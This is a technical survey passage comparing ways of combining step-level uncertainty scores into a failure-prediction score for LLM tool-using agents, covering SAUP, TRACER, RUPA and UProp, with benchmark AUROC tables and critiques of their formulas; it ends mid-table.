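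Oh and colleagues tested the mean on *τ²-Bench* retail and telecom tasks, using GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 and three kinds of step score. The twelve AUROC values ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. When they plotted average uncertainty over a run, the curves for successful and failed runs were hard to tell apart. In telecom, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones.

Researchers faced the choice between the sum and the maximum before agents became common. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2024), Lightman and colleagues proposed both the product and the minimum for scoring mathematical solutions. Oh and colleagues point out that the product corresponds to the sum of uncertainties and the minimum to the largest one.

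The product and the minimum of the step scores can rank solutions to the same problem differently. Suppose one solution has five steps scored 0.95 and another has twelve scored 0.97. The product is higher for the short one (0.77 against 0.69), but the minimum is higher for the long one (0.97 against 0.95). Length and difficulty affect rankings much more when a monitor compares runs of different tasks, because the difficulty is not fixed as it is when choosing between solutions to one problem.

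### Token probabilities on tool-using agents

Bouchard and Chauhan tested how much the choice of rule matters. They ran five models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-4o-mini and MiniMax-M3) on 200 multi-turn tasks from BFCL-v4, a function-calling benchmark, and on the airline (50 tasks), retail (114) and telecom (114) domains of *τ²-Bench*. For each task they recorded one run in which the model always chose its most probable next token.

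They scored each action by the product of its token probabilities, by the geometric mean of those probabilities, and by how concentrated the probability was among the five most likely tokens. They then combined each run's scores by taking the first, mean, minimum or last, and measured how well each result separated successful runs from failed ones. Three scores, four rules and twenty pairings of model and domain give 240 AUROC values.

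For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, taking the mean of the raw token products across steps gave an AUROC of 0.725. On the same runs and step scores, the minimum gave 0.50, the last step 0.42 and the first step 0.228. With the first-step rule, a failed run scored higher than a successful one in about 77% of pairs.

This result does not show that the mean is better in general. When the step score was the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which corrects for length, averaging the step scores gave 0.34 on the same runs. Counting the agent's turns and treating runs with fewer turns as more likely to succeed gave 0.81.

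The table averages the results for the length-corrected score over the five models.

| Domain | First | Mean | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-v4 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Airline | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Telecom | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Retail | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.52 |

The mean was the best of the four rules on BFCL-v4 and the worst on airline and telecom. A rule's performance could also vary by domain for a single model. With gpt-4o-mini, the minimum had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail but 0.24 on telecom, which is worse than chance. An operator who used it on telecom to set aside the runs with the lowest confidence would have kept runs that succeeded less often than a random selection.

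The mean may do so badly on airline tasks because of how agents fail. All five models made more tool calls in failed airline runs than in successful ones. MiniMax-M3 averaged 11.7 calls in failures and 4.8 in successes. A repeated call copies text already in the record, so the model probably assigns its tokens high probabilities, and a run full of such calls would have a high average. The experiment did not test this explanation. On airline tasks, a count of turns had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.78 for every model, while no combination of score and rule exceeded 0.62. However, the count has the advantage of using each run's final length.

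Of the 240 AUROC values, 91 were below 0.5. Only 21 of those had a 95% interval entirely below 0.5, 15 on telecom and 5 on airline. If none of the scores were informative, about 6 of the 240 intervals would still fall entirely below 0.5. So some of the reversed rankings are probably real, but most of the 91 values may just come from weak or useless scores.

In eight of Bouchard and Chauhan's twenty pairings, there were fewer than twenty successes or fewer than twenty failures, and the intervals typically extended 0.17 to either side. They therefore treat the ranking of rules within a pairing as a description of their data, not an established result. Their findings apply to agents that write each action as plain text, which makes the token probabilities visible, and to scores that ignore the model's reasoning.

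Across the fifteen *τ²-Bench* pairings, the best single combination was the raw token product at the last step, with an average AUROC of 0.53. Choosing the best combination for each pairing after seeing the results raised the average only to 0.62, and that figure is too optimistic because some combinations came out best by chance. Changing the rule can ruin a token-probability score, but even the best rule did not produce a good score on these tasks.

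### Stated confidences

The last step looks much better when agents state their confidence. Zhang and colleagues compared the last, mean and minimum rules for seven versions of an agent on 140 household tasks in ALFWorld and 140 tasks in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In all fourteen comparisons, the last step had the highest AUROC and the minimum had the lowest. For a plain agent on ALFWorld, the AUROC was 0.91 for the last step, 0.78 for the mean and 0.67 for the minimum.

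One likely reason is that an agent on these tasks can often see whether it has finished. A household agent has good grounds for confidence at the end if it has put the clean mug on the desk, but not if it reaches the 50-step limit while still looking for the mug. Its confidence at the last step mostly reflects a result it has already observed. That confidence is useful for separating successful runs from failed ones after they end, but this doesn't show that confidence stated halfway through would predict the result equally well.

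The minimum had the lowest calibration error in nine of the fourteen comparisons. The agents were usually overconfident, so the rule that gives the lowest number tends to be closest to the success rate. Matsnev found the same with GPT-5.1 in one version of a WebShop agent, where the calibration error was 0.48 for the last step and 0.24 for the minimum. The improvement comes from lowering the numbers. Fitting a calibration curve to the last-step confidence could achieve the same improvement without worsening the ranking.

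Matsnev tested three ways of asking for confidence with five models, using 100 tasks from each set. One of the three ways used the agent from Zhang and colleagues that keeps its past confidences in memory, so Matsnev's results can be compared with theirs. The table gives the AUROC of each rule for that agent. Matsnev's figures are for GPT-5.1. REAL is a set of tasks on simulated copies of real websites.

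| Tasks | Source | Last | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Zhang and colleagues | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| ALFWorld | Matsnev | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Zhang and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| WebShop | Matsnev | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| REAL | Matsnev | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The two studies agree on ALFWorld but disagree on WebShop, where the last step was best in one and worst in the other. The ranking of the methods also changes with the model. When agents stated their confidence on WebShop but did not keep it in memory, the last step scored higher than the mean for GPT-5.1 (0.86 against 0.78) and lower for GLM-4.7 (0.86 against 0.94). Matsnev gives no intervals, and with 100 tasks some of these differences could be noise. On REAL, some agents succeeded on only about 2% of tasks, so their AUROC values depend on one or two successes.

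Matsnev also tested a product of the step confidences, which had some of the highest values on ALFWorld. Random numbers in place of the confidences did about as well, so these values mostly reflect the length of the runs. Such a strong dependence on length suggests that the calculation used a plain product, not the geometric mean in the paper's formula.

The choice of rule can reverse a comparison between two ways of measuring confidence. For GPT-5.1 on WebShop, keeping past confidences in memory lowered the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.81 under the last-step rule but raised it from 0.78 to 0.86 under the mean. Matsnev describes the rule as a hidden setting that can matter more than the method under test.

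### Choosing a rule for a particular agent

On this evidence, no fixed rule is safe to adopt without testing it on the agent and tasks in question. Using the last step's confidence is a reasonable first choice if the agent states its confidence and can observe whether the task is done. No rule is a comparable default for token probabilities on customer-service tasks, because each was near or below chance for some models.

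Once labelled runs exist, an engineer can easily test all the rules on the same logs, but getting enough runs is harder. By the usual standard error formula, a rule with an AUROC of 0.6 needs about 250 successes and 250 failures for a 95% interval of ±0.05. None of these studies used a set of tasks that large. Comparing two rules on the same logs takes fewer runs, because unusually easy or hard runs affect both rules.

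An engineer who picks the best of several rules should test it on a separate set of runs, because its score on the runs used to choose it will be too high. The comparison should also include the number of steps as a baseline, since a rule that predicts success no better than the step count adds nothing.

The result may also not hold for other kinds of request. Matsnev removed details such as colour and size from half of the WebShop instructions. For GPT-5.1 without the confidence memory, the AUROC of the mean then fell from 0.78 to 0.37, which is worse than chance.

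## Weighting steps by the agent's situation

Taking the mean counts every step equally, while the minimum, first-step and last-step rules each use only one step. A compromise is to use every step but give each a situational weight, a factor that makes its uncertainty count for more or less depending on the agent's circumstances at that step. In the flight change, doubt about the fee matters more than doubt about how to phrase the request for consent. Doubt also matters more when the agent has strayed from the task than during a routine lookup.

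*SAUP* (Situation Awareness Uncertainty Propagation; Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early method that uses such weights. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) presented the conference version, titled *Uncertainty Propagation on LLM Agent*.

### How SAUP computes its score

SAUP gives each step i an uncertainty score Uᵢ and a situational weight Wᵢ. It then combines the N steps of a run:

U = √( [(W₁U₁)² + (W₂U₂)² + … + (W_N U_N)²] / N )

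This is the root mean square (RMS) of the weighted uncertainties. A higher score means the agent's final answer is more likely to be wrong. Zhao and colleagues say that in practice they also use "an extra logical term for numerical stability", but they don't define it, so implementing the printed formula may not reproduce their scores exactly.

Any method of scoring a single step's uncertainty can supply Uᵢ. Zhao and colleagues use normalised entropy, which here means the average negative log probability of the tokens in the step's thought and action. If every token has a probability of 0.95, Uᵢ is −ln 0.95, or 0.051, however long the step is. (Their printed equation omits the minus sign, but this doesn't affect the result because Uᵢ is squared.) Because the average covers both parts, a long thought made of high-probability tokens can hide uncertainty about the action. Suppose the thought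 has 190 tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, and the action has ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The action alone would score 0.69, but the whole step scores 0.05.

The weights depend on two distances. The first is between the user's question and the trajectory so far, and it grows as the agent drifts from the task. The second is between the agent's action and the observation that came back. If the agent handling the flight change looks up hotel cancellation rules and finds them, the first distance is large and the second is small. If it asks for the fare rules and gets a page about baggage, the second distance is large. Zhao and colleagues calculate each distance as the inverse of a score from RoBERTa, a small language model that scores text but does not write it. Their version was trained on SQuAD v2, a set of reading-comprehension questions, some of which cannot be answered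 from the accompanying passage.

They test four ways of setting the weights:

| Version | Weight of a step |
|---|---|
| Position | Larger for steps nearer the final answer |
| Distance | The sum of the two distances |
| Hybrid | A combination of position and distance |
| Learned | Derived from a hidden Markov model of the distances |

In a hidden Markov model, each step has a state that can't be observed. That state depends only on the one before it, and each state tends to produce certain observable values. In SAUP, the hidden states are being on track, moderately off track and badly off track, and the observable values are the distances. Zhao and colleagues label the states in a set of training runs by hand, then fit the model with Baum–Welch, a standard algorithm for estimating how often states change and what values each one produces.

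In this model, a single odd reading can have a limited effect on a step's weight. Suppose the earlier steps suggest that, when the agent works out the fee, it is on track with probability 0.85, moderately off track with probability 0.10 and badly off track with probability 0.05. Suppose also that the distance at that step is large, and that a distance of that size is four times as likely when the agent is moderately off track as when it is on track, and eight times as likely when it is badly off track. The three probabilities become 0.52, 0.24 and 0.24. With weights of 1, 2 and 3 for the three states, the average weight is 1.7. The same reading after several other large distances would produce a weight closer to 3.

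This averaging is only one option. SAUP's published algorithm defines the learned version as a function from a list of distances to a list of weights, and it does not specify a number for each state. The algorithm adds the two distances together before passing them to the model, whereas the paper's text describes a model that takes them as a pair.

### The flight change with a heavier fee step

Each step's uncertainty is one minus its confidence. For the flight change, the five uncertainties are 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.05. If every weight is 1, the squares add up to 0.0163, their average is 0.00326, and the score is the square root of that average, 0.057. If the agent's work on the fee has drifted from the request and that step gets a weight of 3, its weighted uncertainty rises from 0.10 to 0.30, and the score rises to 0.139.

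The weighted score is higher than the largest single-step uncertainty, 0.10. Bouchard and Chauhan list SAUP among the weighted averages that Oh and colleagues cover with their general formula. That formula's result can never exceed the largest step uncertainty, but the result of SAUP's printed formula can.

In their survey, Lin and colleagues describe SAUP differently again, as a plain weighted sum of the step uncertainties, so anyone implementing it from the survey would build a different estimator. For the flight change, that sum is 0.25 with equal weights and 0.45 when the fee step is weighted more heavily. The sum also depends on the number of steps. If steps are equally uncertain and equally weighted, the sum for fifty steps is ten times the sum for five, but the RMS is the same.

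Doubling every weight doubles the score but leaves the ranking of runs unchanged, so the scale is arbitrary and none of these figures is a probability of failure. With a weight of 5 on the fee step, one minus the score is 0.77, which matches the product of the step confidences only by coincidence.

### What the root mean square misses

Squaring gives large uncertainties extra influence, so an unweighted RMS lies between the mean and the maximum. It correctly orders both pairs of runs that the simpler rules ranked wrongly. The fifty-step run with one very doubtful step, which the mean ranked too high, scores 0.128, against 0.040 for the run with a confidence of 0.96 throughout. Of the two twenty-step runs that the minimum ranked wrongly, the riskier one scores 0.050 and the safer one 0.016.

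But the RMS avoids the product's heavy dependence on length only by dropping compounding, so it ignores the extra risk in a longer task. If every step has an uncertainty of 0.05, a run of five steps and a run of fifty steps both score 0.05, although the product gives them a 77% and an 8% chance of success.

Adding easy steps can lower the score. If the airline's agent makes five more routine lookups with an uncertainty of 0.01 each, the unweighted score for the flight change falls from 0.057 to 0.041, though the fee is no clearer. One step with uncertainty u among N − 1 steps with almost no uncertainty gives a score of about u/√N, so a step with an uncertainty of 0.9 contributes 0.40 in a five-step run but 0.09 in a hundred-step run. Its weight would have to grow with the square root of the run's length to keep its influence constant.

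Multiplying by a weight also does little when the agent is confidently wrong. A step with an uncertainty of 0.01 and a weight of 3 contributes only as much as a step with an uncertainty of 0.03 and a weight of 1. In the household runs, Qwen3.5-9B was more confident at its first wrong step (0.86) than on average early in a run (about 0.74). If step uncertainty were one minus stated confidence, the wrong step would need a weight of nearly 2 to count as much as an average early step.

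### The original experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested SAUP on question-answering agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's open model LLaMA 3. The agents answered 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, ten per subject from MMLU (multiple-choice questions in fields such as law and mathematics), and 229 from StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require unstated reasoning steps. The agents searched Wikipedia for HotpotQA and StrategyQA, and Google for MMLU.

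The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong answers from right ones. The first results column shows the best score from up to five existing methods that score only the final step.

| Questions and model | Best final-step method | Unweighted RMS | Position weights | Distance weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, LLaMA 3 8B | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.723 | 0.762 | 0.771 |
| HotpotQA, LLaMA 3 70B | 0.669 | 0.728 | 0.739 | 0.726 | 0.755 |
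| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.797 | 0.773 | 0.778 |
| MMLU, LLaMA 3 8B | 0.555 | 0.624 | 0.634 | 0.660 | 0.669 |
| MMLU, LLaMA 3 70B | 0.605 | 0.615 | 0.636 | 0.619 | 0.638 |
| MMLU, GPT-4o | 0.610 | 0.612 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.626 |
| StrategyQA, LLaMA 3 8B | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.668 | 0.755 | 0.787 |
| StrategyQA, LLaMA 3 70B | 0.610 | 0.629 | 0.641 | 0.809 | 0.783 |
| StrategyQA, GPT-4o | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.734 | 0.806 | 0.809 |

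The learned weights beat the best final-step method in all nine rows, but the gain varied widely. On StrategyQA with the smaller LLaMA model, the AUROC rose from 0.599 to 0.787, which is probably the source of the paper's claim of improvements of "up to 20%". On HotpotQA with GPT-4o, it rose negligibly, from 0.772 to 0.778.

Simple weights sometimes did better than the learned ones. For GPT-4o on HotpotQA, position weights reached an AUROC of 0.797, and even the unweighted RMS (0.782) and the plain mean (0.781) beat the learned weights. For the larger LLaMA model on StrategyQA, distance weights reached 0.809, against 0.783 for the learned weights. The StrategyQA difference could easily be noise, because with 229 questions an AUROC near 0.8 has a 95% interval of at least about ±0.05. The tables give no intervals.

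Averaged over the nine rows, normalised entropy at the final step gives 0.626. Taking the RMS of the same score over all the steps raises this to 0.668, and multiplying each step's score by its distance raises it to 0.726. The hidden Markov model, the only part that requires labelled states, adds 0.009. Most of the learned version's advantage over equal weights therefore comes from the distances it starts with, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that it beats the others "by a clear margin".

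The learned weights also help mainly on StrategyQA, where they beat the unweighted RMS by an average of 0.15, compared with less than 0.03 on HotpotQA and MMLU. Zhao and colleagues attribute the larger gain to StrategyQA's difficulty, because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, in which more uncertainty accumulates.

Another possible explanation is that the distances detect failed searches. A model trained to find answers in a passage, and to recognise when there are none, is well suited to detecting that a Wikipedia page doesn't address the question. For the smaller LLaMA model on StrategyQA, the step uncertainties alone were barely better than chance (0.584), so most of the information in the final score must have come from the distances. The tables do not include a version that uses the distances alone, with every Uᵢ set to 1, which would show whether step uncertainty contributes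 anything on these questions.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) makes the related criticism that SAUP assumes intermediate steps help to predict the result, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure how well uncertainty predicts failure at different points in a run. The gain from 0.626 to 0.668 is some evidence that the earlier steps help, but it comes from agents that look up facts to answer a question, not from long tasks in which actions change a database.

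### Customer-service tasks

Bouchard and Chauhan included five SAUP-inspired scores in their comparison of aggregation rules on tool-using agents. They scored each action by the negative log of its length-corrected token probability and combined the scores with an RMS. They measured the two distances with a general-purpose sentence-similarity model. One score weighted all actions equally, and the others based the weights on position, distance, both, or a three-state hidden Markov model fitted without labels. They ordered the Markov model's states by average distance and weighted each action by the expected severity of its state.

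| Weights | Average AUROC, fifteen *τ²-Bench* pairings of model and domain |
|---|---|
| Position and distance | 0.434 |
| Position | 0.433 |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.427 |
| Distance | 0.426 |
| Equal | 0.426 |
| Best simple rule (raw token product at the last step) | 0.53 |

All five scores were worse than chance on average, so failed runs tended to look more certain than successful ones. The hidden Markov model beat equal weights in only 7 of the 15 pairings. Its average AUROC was 0.34 on telecom, 0.39 on airline and 0.55 on retail. It averaged 0.59 on the function-calling tasks of BFCL-v4.

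Bouchard and Chauhan do not count this as a replication, or as evidence for or against the original method. SAUP scores a thought and an action together, but their logs did not contain cleanly separated thoughts. They also had no hand-labelled states, which the learned version of SAUP requires, and their distances came from a different model.

Bouchard and Chauhan also normalised the weights within each run, so that long runs would not get high scores merely for being long. This difference may matter just as much. Suppose one run has a distance of 0.8 at every step, another has 0.2 at every step, and every step in both has an uncertainty of 0.1. SAUP's distance version scores the runs 0.08 and 0.02, so the first looks four times as risky. After normalisation within runs, both get the same score. If SAUP's gain on StrategyQA came mainly from runs that were far from the question throughout,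 this adaptation would have removed most of it.

The results show that weighting steps helps little when the underlying step score tends to rank tasks in the wrong order. Equal weights gave an average AUROC of 0.426, below the 0.5 expected by chance, and no weighting scheme raised it by more than 0.008. The RMS of these step scores fails in the same domains as their mean.

### Labels and access

The learned version needs someone to read runs and mark, at each step, how far the agent has strayed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this is slow and expensive, that annotators make mistakes, and that the weights may not carry over to more complex settings. They chose a hidden Markov model partly because it needs few examples. In their tests on StrategyQA, neural networks designed for sequences improved with more labelled data, but a small transformer needed an impractical amount.

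Labels from question answering would probably not suit an airline's agent. When an agent answers a question, a search result that doesn't mention the question's subject is usually a bad sign. In the flight change, the agent has to ask for a customer number and read out a fee, though neither step resembles the request to fly later. A model trained on question-answering runs could treat these necessary steps as drift. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, likewise object that SAUP needs labels from the domain in which it will be used.

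Matsnev adds that SAUP depends on token probabilities or labelled runs, which are usually unavailable to teams that can use a model only through a company's API. The position and distance versions need no labels, and any other step score could replace the token probabilities. The original tests don't show how well SAUP works with the agent's stated confidence, which many teams could obtain more easily.

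*Uncertainty-Aware Self-Correction for Coding Agents* applies a simplified version of SAUP to software-engineering tasks.

### Adding warning signs instead of multiplying

Two schemes from 2026 keep SAUP's idea that the agent's circumstances matter but abandon its multiplication. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, start from the problem of the confident mistake, such as a failed call that the agent keeps repeating. TRACER takes the largest of several risk signals at each step:

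- the average negative log probability of the tokens that carry content, leaving out common words, numbers and highly predictable tokens
- how closely the agent's message repeats one of its recent messages, in both meaning and wording
- how far a tool's result is in meaning from the call that produced it
- how far the user's reply is in meaning from the agent's message

Each signal except the first has an adjustable multiplier. If the token score is 0.05 and the repetition signal is 0.9 with a multiplier of 1, the step's risk is 0.9. SAUP would need a weight of 18 on the token score to get the same result.

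TRACER then combines the steps by averaging only the riskiest ones and mixing that average with the single highest risk. Suppose a fifty-step run has one step with a risk of 0.9 and forty-nine with 0.1. The average of the riskiest tenth is 0.26. If that average and the highest risk count equally, the run scores 0.58, compared with an RMS of 0.16. A single bad step therefore counts for more than in an RMS, although averaging it with the other steps in the riskiest tenth still dilutes it.

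Tayebati and colleagues tested TRACER on *τ²-Bench* with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. TRACER had the highest AUROC in all nine pairings of model and domain. SAUP's AUROC ranged from 0.428 to 0.673 and was lower than that of plain normalised entropy in eight of the nine. A version of TRACER that multiplies its signals, as SAUP does, averaged 0.64, compared with 0.73 for the version that takes the largest signal.

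*From Sequence to Structure* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) weights earlier steps by how they relate to the current one. Its method, RUPA, links each step to earlier events in the record, such as the latest user message, a similar past action or an error message. A link's strength depends on its type: 0.95 for a repeated action, 0.85 for feedback that signals failure, and 0.35 for simply being the previous event. Strength also shrinks by a fifth for each further step back, so a repeated action three steps back has a strength of 0.95 × 0.8², or 0.61, which is still more than the previous event's 0.35. RUPA also scales each type of link by a coefficient it estimates from the runs.

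RUPA takes a weighted average of the linked steps' uncertainty, combines it with a fading average of all past uncertainty, and adds the result to the current step's own uncertainty. Suppose the airline's agent works out a fee with an uncertainty of only 0.02, but the linked steps average 0.60 and the fading average is 0.40. With RUPA's default settings, the history contributes 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.54, so the step scores 0.56. Adding the history lets a step with little uncertainty of its own score high when the steps it builds on are uncertain, which is hard to achieve by multiplying its own small uncertainty by a weight.

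Ma and colleagues compared RUPA with SAUP and TRACER on six open models. The table shows their average AUROCs on *τ²-Bench* next to those from TRACER's own evaluation.

| Evaluation on *τ²-Bench* | Entropy without weights | SAUP | TRACER | RUPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayebati and colleagues, three models | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.73 | not tested |
| Ma and colleagues, six models | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

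TRACER's large advantage over SAUP in its own evaluation disappears in the second one. The two evaluations used different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other. But each new method did best in the study that introduced it, which often happens when researchers tune their own method more carefully than the baselines. Neither study explains, in describing its baselines, where the labelled states for SAUP came from, so both may have tested a weaker version.

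SAUP did better in the study by Ma and colleagues, which also covered computer-terminal tasks and GAIA, a set of general research questions. Averaged over the three task sets, its AUROC was higher than that of plain entropy for all six models, by 0.004 to 0.050. The choice of model mattered far more than the weights, since SAUP's average AUROC ranged from 0.520 for GPT-oss-120B to 0.842 for Gemma 4 31B.

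Neither study included step count as a baseline. In Bouchard and Chauhan's airline runs, fewer turns predicted success with an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.78, while TRACER reached 0.73 to 0.74 on the same domain with other models. Part of TRACER's success may come from detecting long, repetitive runs, which a step count would also detect.

Tayebati and colleagues also report that, with Gemini 2.5 Pro on telecom tasks, TRACER raised an alarm within the first fifth of the run in 97.4% of failed runs. They measured this only on failed runs, so an operator can't tell from the figure how many successful runs would also have set off the alarm.

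Ma and colleagues tested whether RUPA's links matter by replacing them with random ones. With MiniMax-M2.7, average AUROC fell from 0.718 to 0.681, about the same as with no links (0.678). RUPA's choice of links therefore seems to help, although the study gives no confidence intervals for this difference of about 0.04.

The agent also used the scores during runs, proposing several actions at each step and taking the one with the lowest score. On the terminal tasks, Qwen3.5-27B solved 10.5% when it chose among the proposals at random, 14.1% with plain entropy, 15.0% with SAUP and 21.3% with RUPA. SAUP's weights therefore added less than one percentage point over plain entropy.

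## Uncertainty inherited from earlier decisions

Weighting a step's own uncertainty helps little when that uncertainty is low only because the agent treats an earlier guess as correct. For example, the airline's agent may guess the meaning of an ambiguous fare rule, then calculate the fee with complete confidence. To estimate how much uncertainty the fee inherits from the guess, a monitor needs to measure how strongly one decision depends on another.

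The entropy of a decision is the expected negative logarithm of the probability of the agent's choice. With base-2 logarithms, a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, and a decision with only one possible outcome has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between two decisions is the average amount by which learning one lowers the entropy of the other. It is 0 if the decisions are independent, and 1 bit if the first is a fair coin flip and the second always copies it.

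### Splitting a step's uncertainty

Duan and colleagues use these two quantities in their method, UProp. For the decision yₜ that the agent makes at step t, the split is

H(yₜ) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) + I(yₜ; y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The left side is the entropy of the decision given only the user's request. The first term on the right is the intrinsic uncertainty, which remains after the earlier decisions are known. The second is the extrinsic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which earlier decisions the agent would make. Duan and colleagues write the extrinsic uncertainty as a sum with one term for each earlier decision.

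Suppose the agent reads an ambiguous fare rule in one of two ways, each half the time. With one reading, it charges $50 in 90% of runs and $80 in the rest, and with the other, the proportions are reversed. Before the run, the two fees are equally likely, so the fee has an entropy of 1 bit. Once the agent has chosen a reading, the entropy is 0.47 bits. The other 0.53 bits are extrinsic because they come from the choice of reading, and a score based only on the fee step would miss them.

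### Estimating the inherited part

The intrinsic part is easy to estimate by sampling the same decision several times. The extrinsic part is much harder, because the dependence between two decisions involves every sequence of decisions that could come between them. If an agent chooses among ten actions at each step and five steps lie between the two decisions, there are 100,000 possible sequences. Each one also has to run in the environment, because the agent's later choices depend on what it observes.

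UProp instead samples a small number of complete paths, ten by default. At each step of a path, it draws ten candidate decisions from the model, picks one at random according to its probability and carries it out. A five-step task takes 500 model calls this way, whereas following all ten candidates at every step would take 111,110.

Along each path, UProp measures how much the earlier choice changed the probabilities of the current decision:

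average of log [ p(yₜ | earlier choice) / p(yₜ) ]

Averaged over all possible earlier choices, this equals the mutual information. The model gives the numerator directly. The denominator is the decision's probability averaged over the agent's possible earlier choices, so it can't be computed from the sampled path alone, which contains only one of them.

Duan and colleagues fill the gap with an approximation. They assume that candidates similar to the earlier choice would have led to the same next decision, and they give each candidate a weight that shrinks as its text differs more from the choice:

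K(d) = (e^(−d²/2) / √(2π))ᴺ

Here d is the distance between the two actions according to a simple string-matching tool, and N is the number of candidates. After this substitution, the probability of the current decision appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. The extrinsic term becomes

−log [ K(d₁) + K(d₂) + … + K(d_N) ]

UProp's estimate of inherited uncertainty is meant to measure how strongly the current decision depends on the earlier one, but it ends up depending only on how varied the candidates were at the earlier step. If the agent could word its request for the passenger's consent in ten different ways, UProp assigns a lot of inherited uncertainty to the next step, even if the agent would make the same flight change after any of them.

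The formula as printed also has a scaling problem. Duan and colleagues say that an earlier step with no variety passes on no uncertainty, but the formula gives 6.9 in natural logarithms for ten identical candidates. Dropping the constant √(2π) and averaging the weights instead of adding them brings this to 0. The calculations below use this corrected version.

Longer runs have more extrinsic terms, so UProp divides each path's total by a normaliser, the sum over the path's steps of 1 + (extrinsic / intrinsic). To score an answer, it then averages only the paths that end in that answer. If only two of the ten paths reach the agent's answer, the score is the average of those two and doesn't reflect how many paths disagreed.

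### What the experiments found

Duan and colleagues tested UProp with five models on 200 questions from StrategyQA and on AgentBench-OS, a set of 144 tasks in which an agent types commands into a Linux terminal. The best baseline on both was predictive entropy, estimated from the same samples and averaged over the steps. UProp's average AUROC was 0.771 on AgentBench-OS, against 0.748 for predictive entropy, and 0.628 on StrategyQA, against 0.593.

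UProp beat every step-averaged baseline for four of the five models on each task set. Much of the average gain came from one model, Gemma-2-27B. Without it, UProp's average lead over predictive entropy is less than 0.02 on both sets. The tables don't include confidence intervals. With 144 tasks, a single model's AUROC near 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.08, although comparing two scores on the same runs is less noisy.

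Duan and colleagues ran an ablation, removing each kind of uncertainty from the method in turn. The table shows the averages over the five models.

| Score on AgentBench-OS | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| UProp | 0.771 |
| Extrinsic uncertainty only | 0.740 |
| Intrinsic uncertainty only | 0.718 |
| Predictive entropy averaged over steps (baseline) | 0.748 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that the extrinsic part of UProp is essential because removing it lowers the score by 0.053. But the intrinsic part is itself predictive entropy, so UProp without the extrinsic part should score about the same as the predictive-entropy baseline, and it scores 0.030 lower. The baseline is the fairer comparison, and UProp's gain over it is 0.023.

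They also found that intrinsic uncertainty accounts for much of the total in the first few steps and extrinsic uncertainty dominates afterwards. Some of this shift is built into the method, because the first step has no earlier decisions to inherit from and each later step has one more extrinsic term than the step before. If the software follows the printed formula, each of those terms also adds at least 6.9, whatever the agent does. The growing extrinsic share is therefore weak evidence that real agents inherit more uncertainty at later steps.

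### An agent that copies a coin flip

To see what UProp's total measures, suppose a two-step agent picks one of two flights by a fair coin flip and then books that flight. The two possible runs are equally likely, so the entropy of the whole run is 1 bit.

At the first step, the intrinsic uncertainty is 1 bit and the extrinsic uncertainty is 0. At the second step, the intrinsic uncertainty is 0 because the agent has nothing left to decide, and the extrinsic uncertainty is 1 bit because the booking depends completely on the coin flip. The split is correct at each step, but adding the terms counts the coin flip twice, giving 2 bits.

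The total is too high because it counts the coin flip twice. By the chain rule for entropy, the entropy of a run is the sum of the intrinsic terms alone. Adding the extrinsic terms gives the sum of each step's entropy as seen before the run starts, which exceeds the entropy of the run whenever the steps depend on one another.

Duan and colleagues claim in Theorem 1 that the estimate converges to the entropy of the run as the number of sampled paths grows. The last line of their proof sets the sum of the steps' separate entropies equal to the entropy of the run, which is true only if the steps are independent. In that case, every extrinsic term is 0. For the copied coin, the estimate would converge to 2 bits even if every term were estimated perfectly, but the run's entropy is 1 bit. The theorem therefore fails in the cases UProp was designed for, where steps depend on earlier ones.

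A score can rank runs well without being a correct entropy. Counting an early guess again at each step that relies on it might improve the ranking, if such guesses cause most failures. But the total can't distinguish one guess that nine later steps copy from ten separate guesses. If each guess is between two equally likely options and only one is right, both runs total 10 bits, but the agent that copies succeeds half the time and the other succeeds about once in 1,000 runs.

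The approximation for the extrinsic term has a similar weakness. If the ten candidates at the first step are split evenly between the two flights, and the two actions are at a distance of 1, the corrected formula gives 0.99 bits, which is almost exactly right for the copying agent. It also gives 0.99 bits if the second step is an unrelated coin flip, although the true mutual information is 0.

The claim in Theorem 2 that this approximation converges to the true value does not fix the problem. As the number of candidates grows, the weight of any candidate that differs from the choice approaches zero. The corrected estimate, averaged over paths, then approaches the entropy of the earlier decision. That entropy is the most uncertainty the later decision could inherit from the earlier one, and the later decision inherits that much only if it fully reveals the earlier one.

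The normaliser works against UProp's purpose. For each step, 1 + (extrinsic / intrinsic) equals total uncertainty divided by intrinsic uncertainty, so the normalised score is a weighted harmonic mean of the intrinsic uncertainties, and extrinsic uncertainty affects only the weights. The table shows the score for different probabilities that the second step copies the first rather than doing the opposite.

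| Chance that step 2 copies step 1 | Intrinsic uncertainty, step 2 | Extrinsic uncertainty, step 2 | Total for both steps | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
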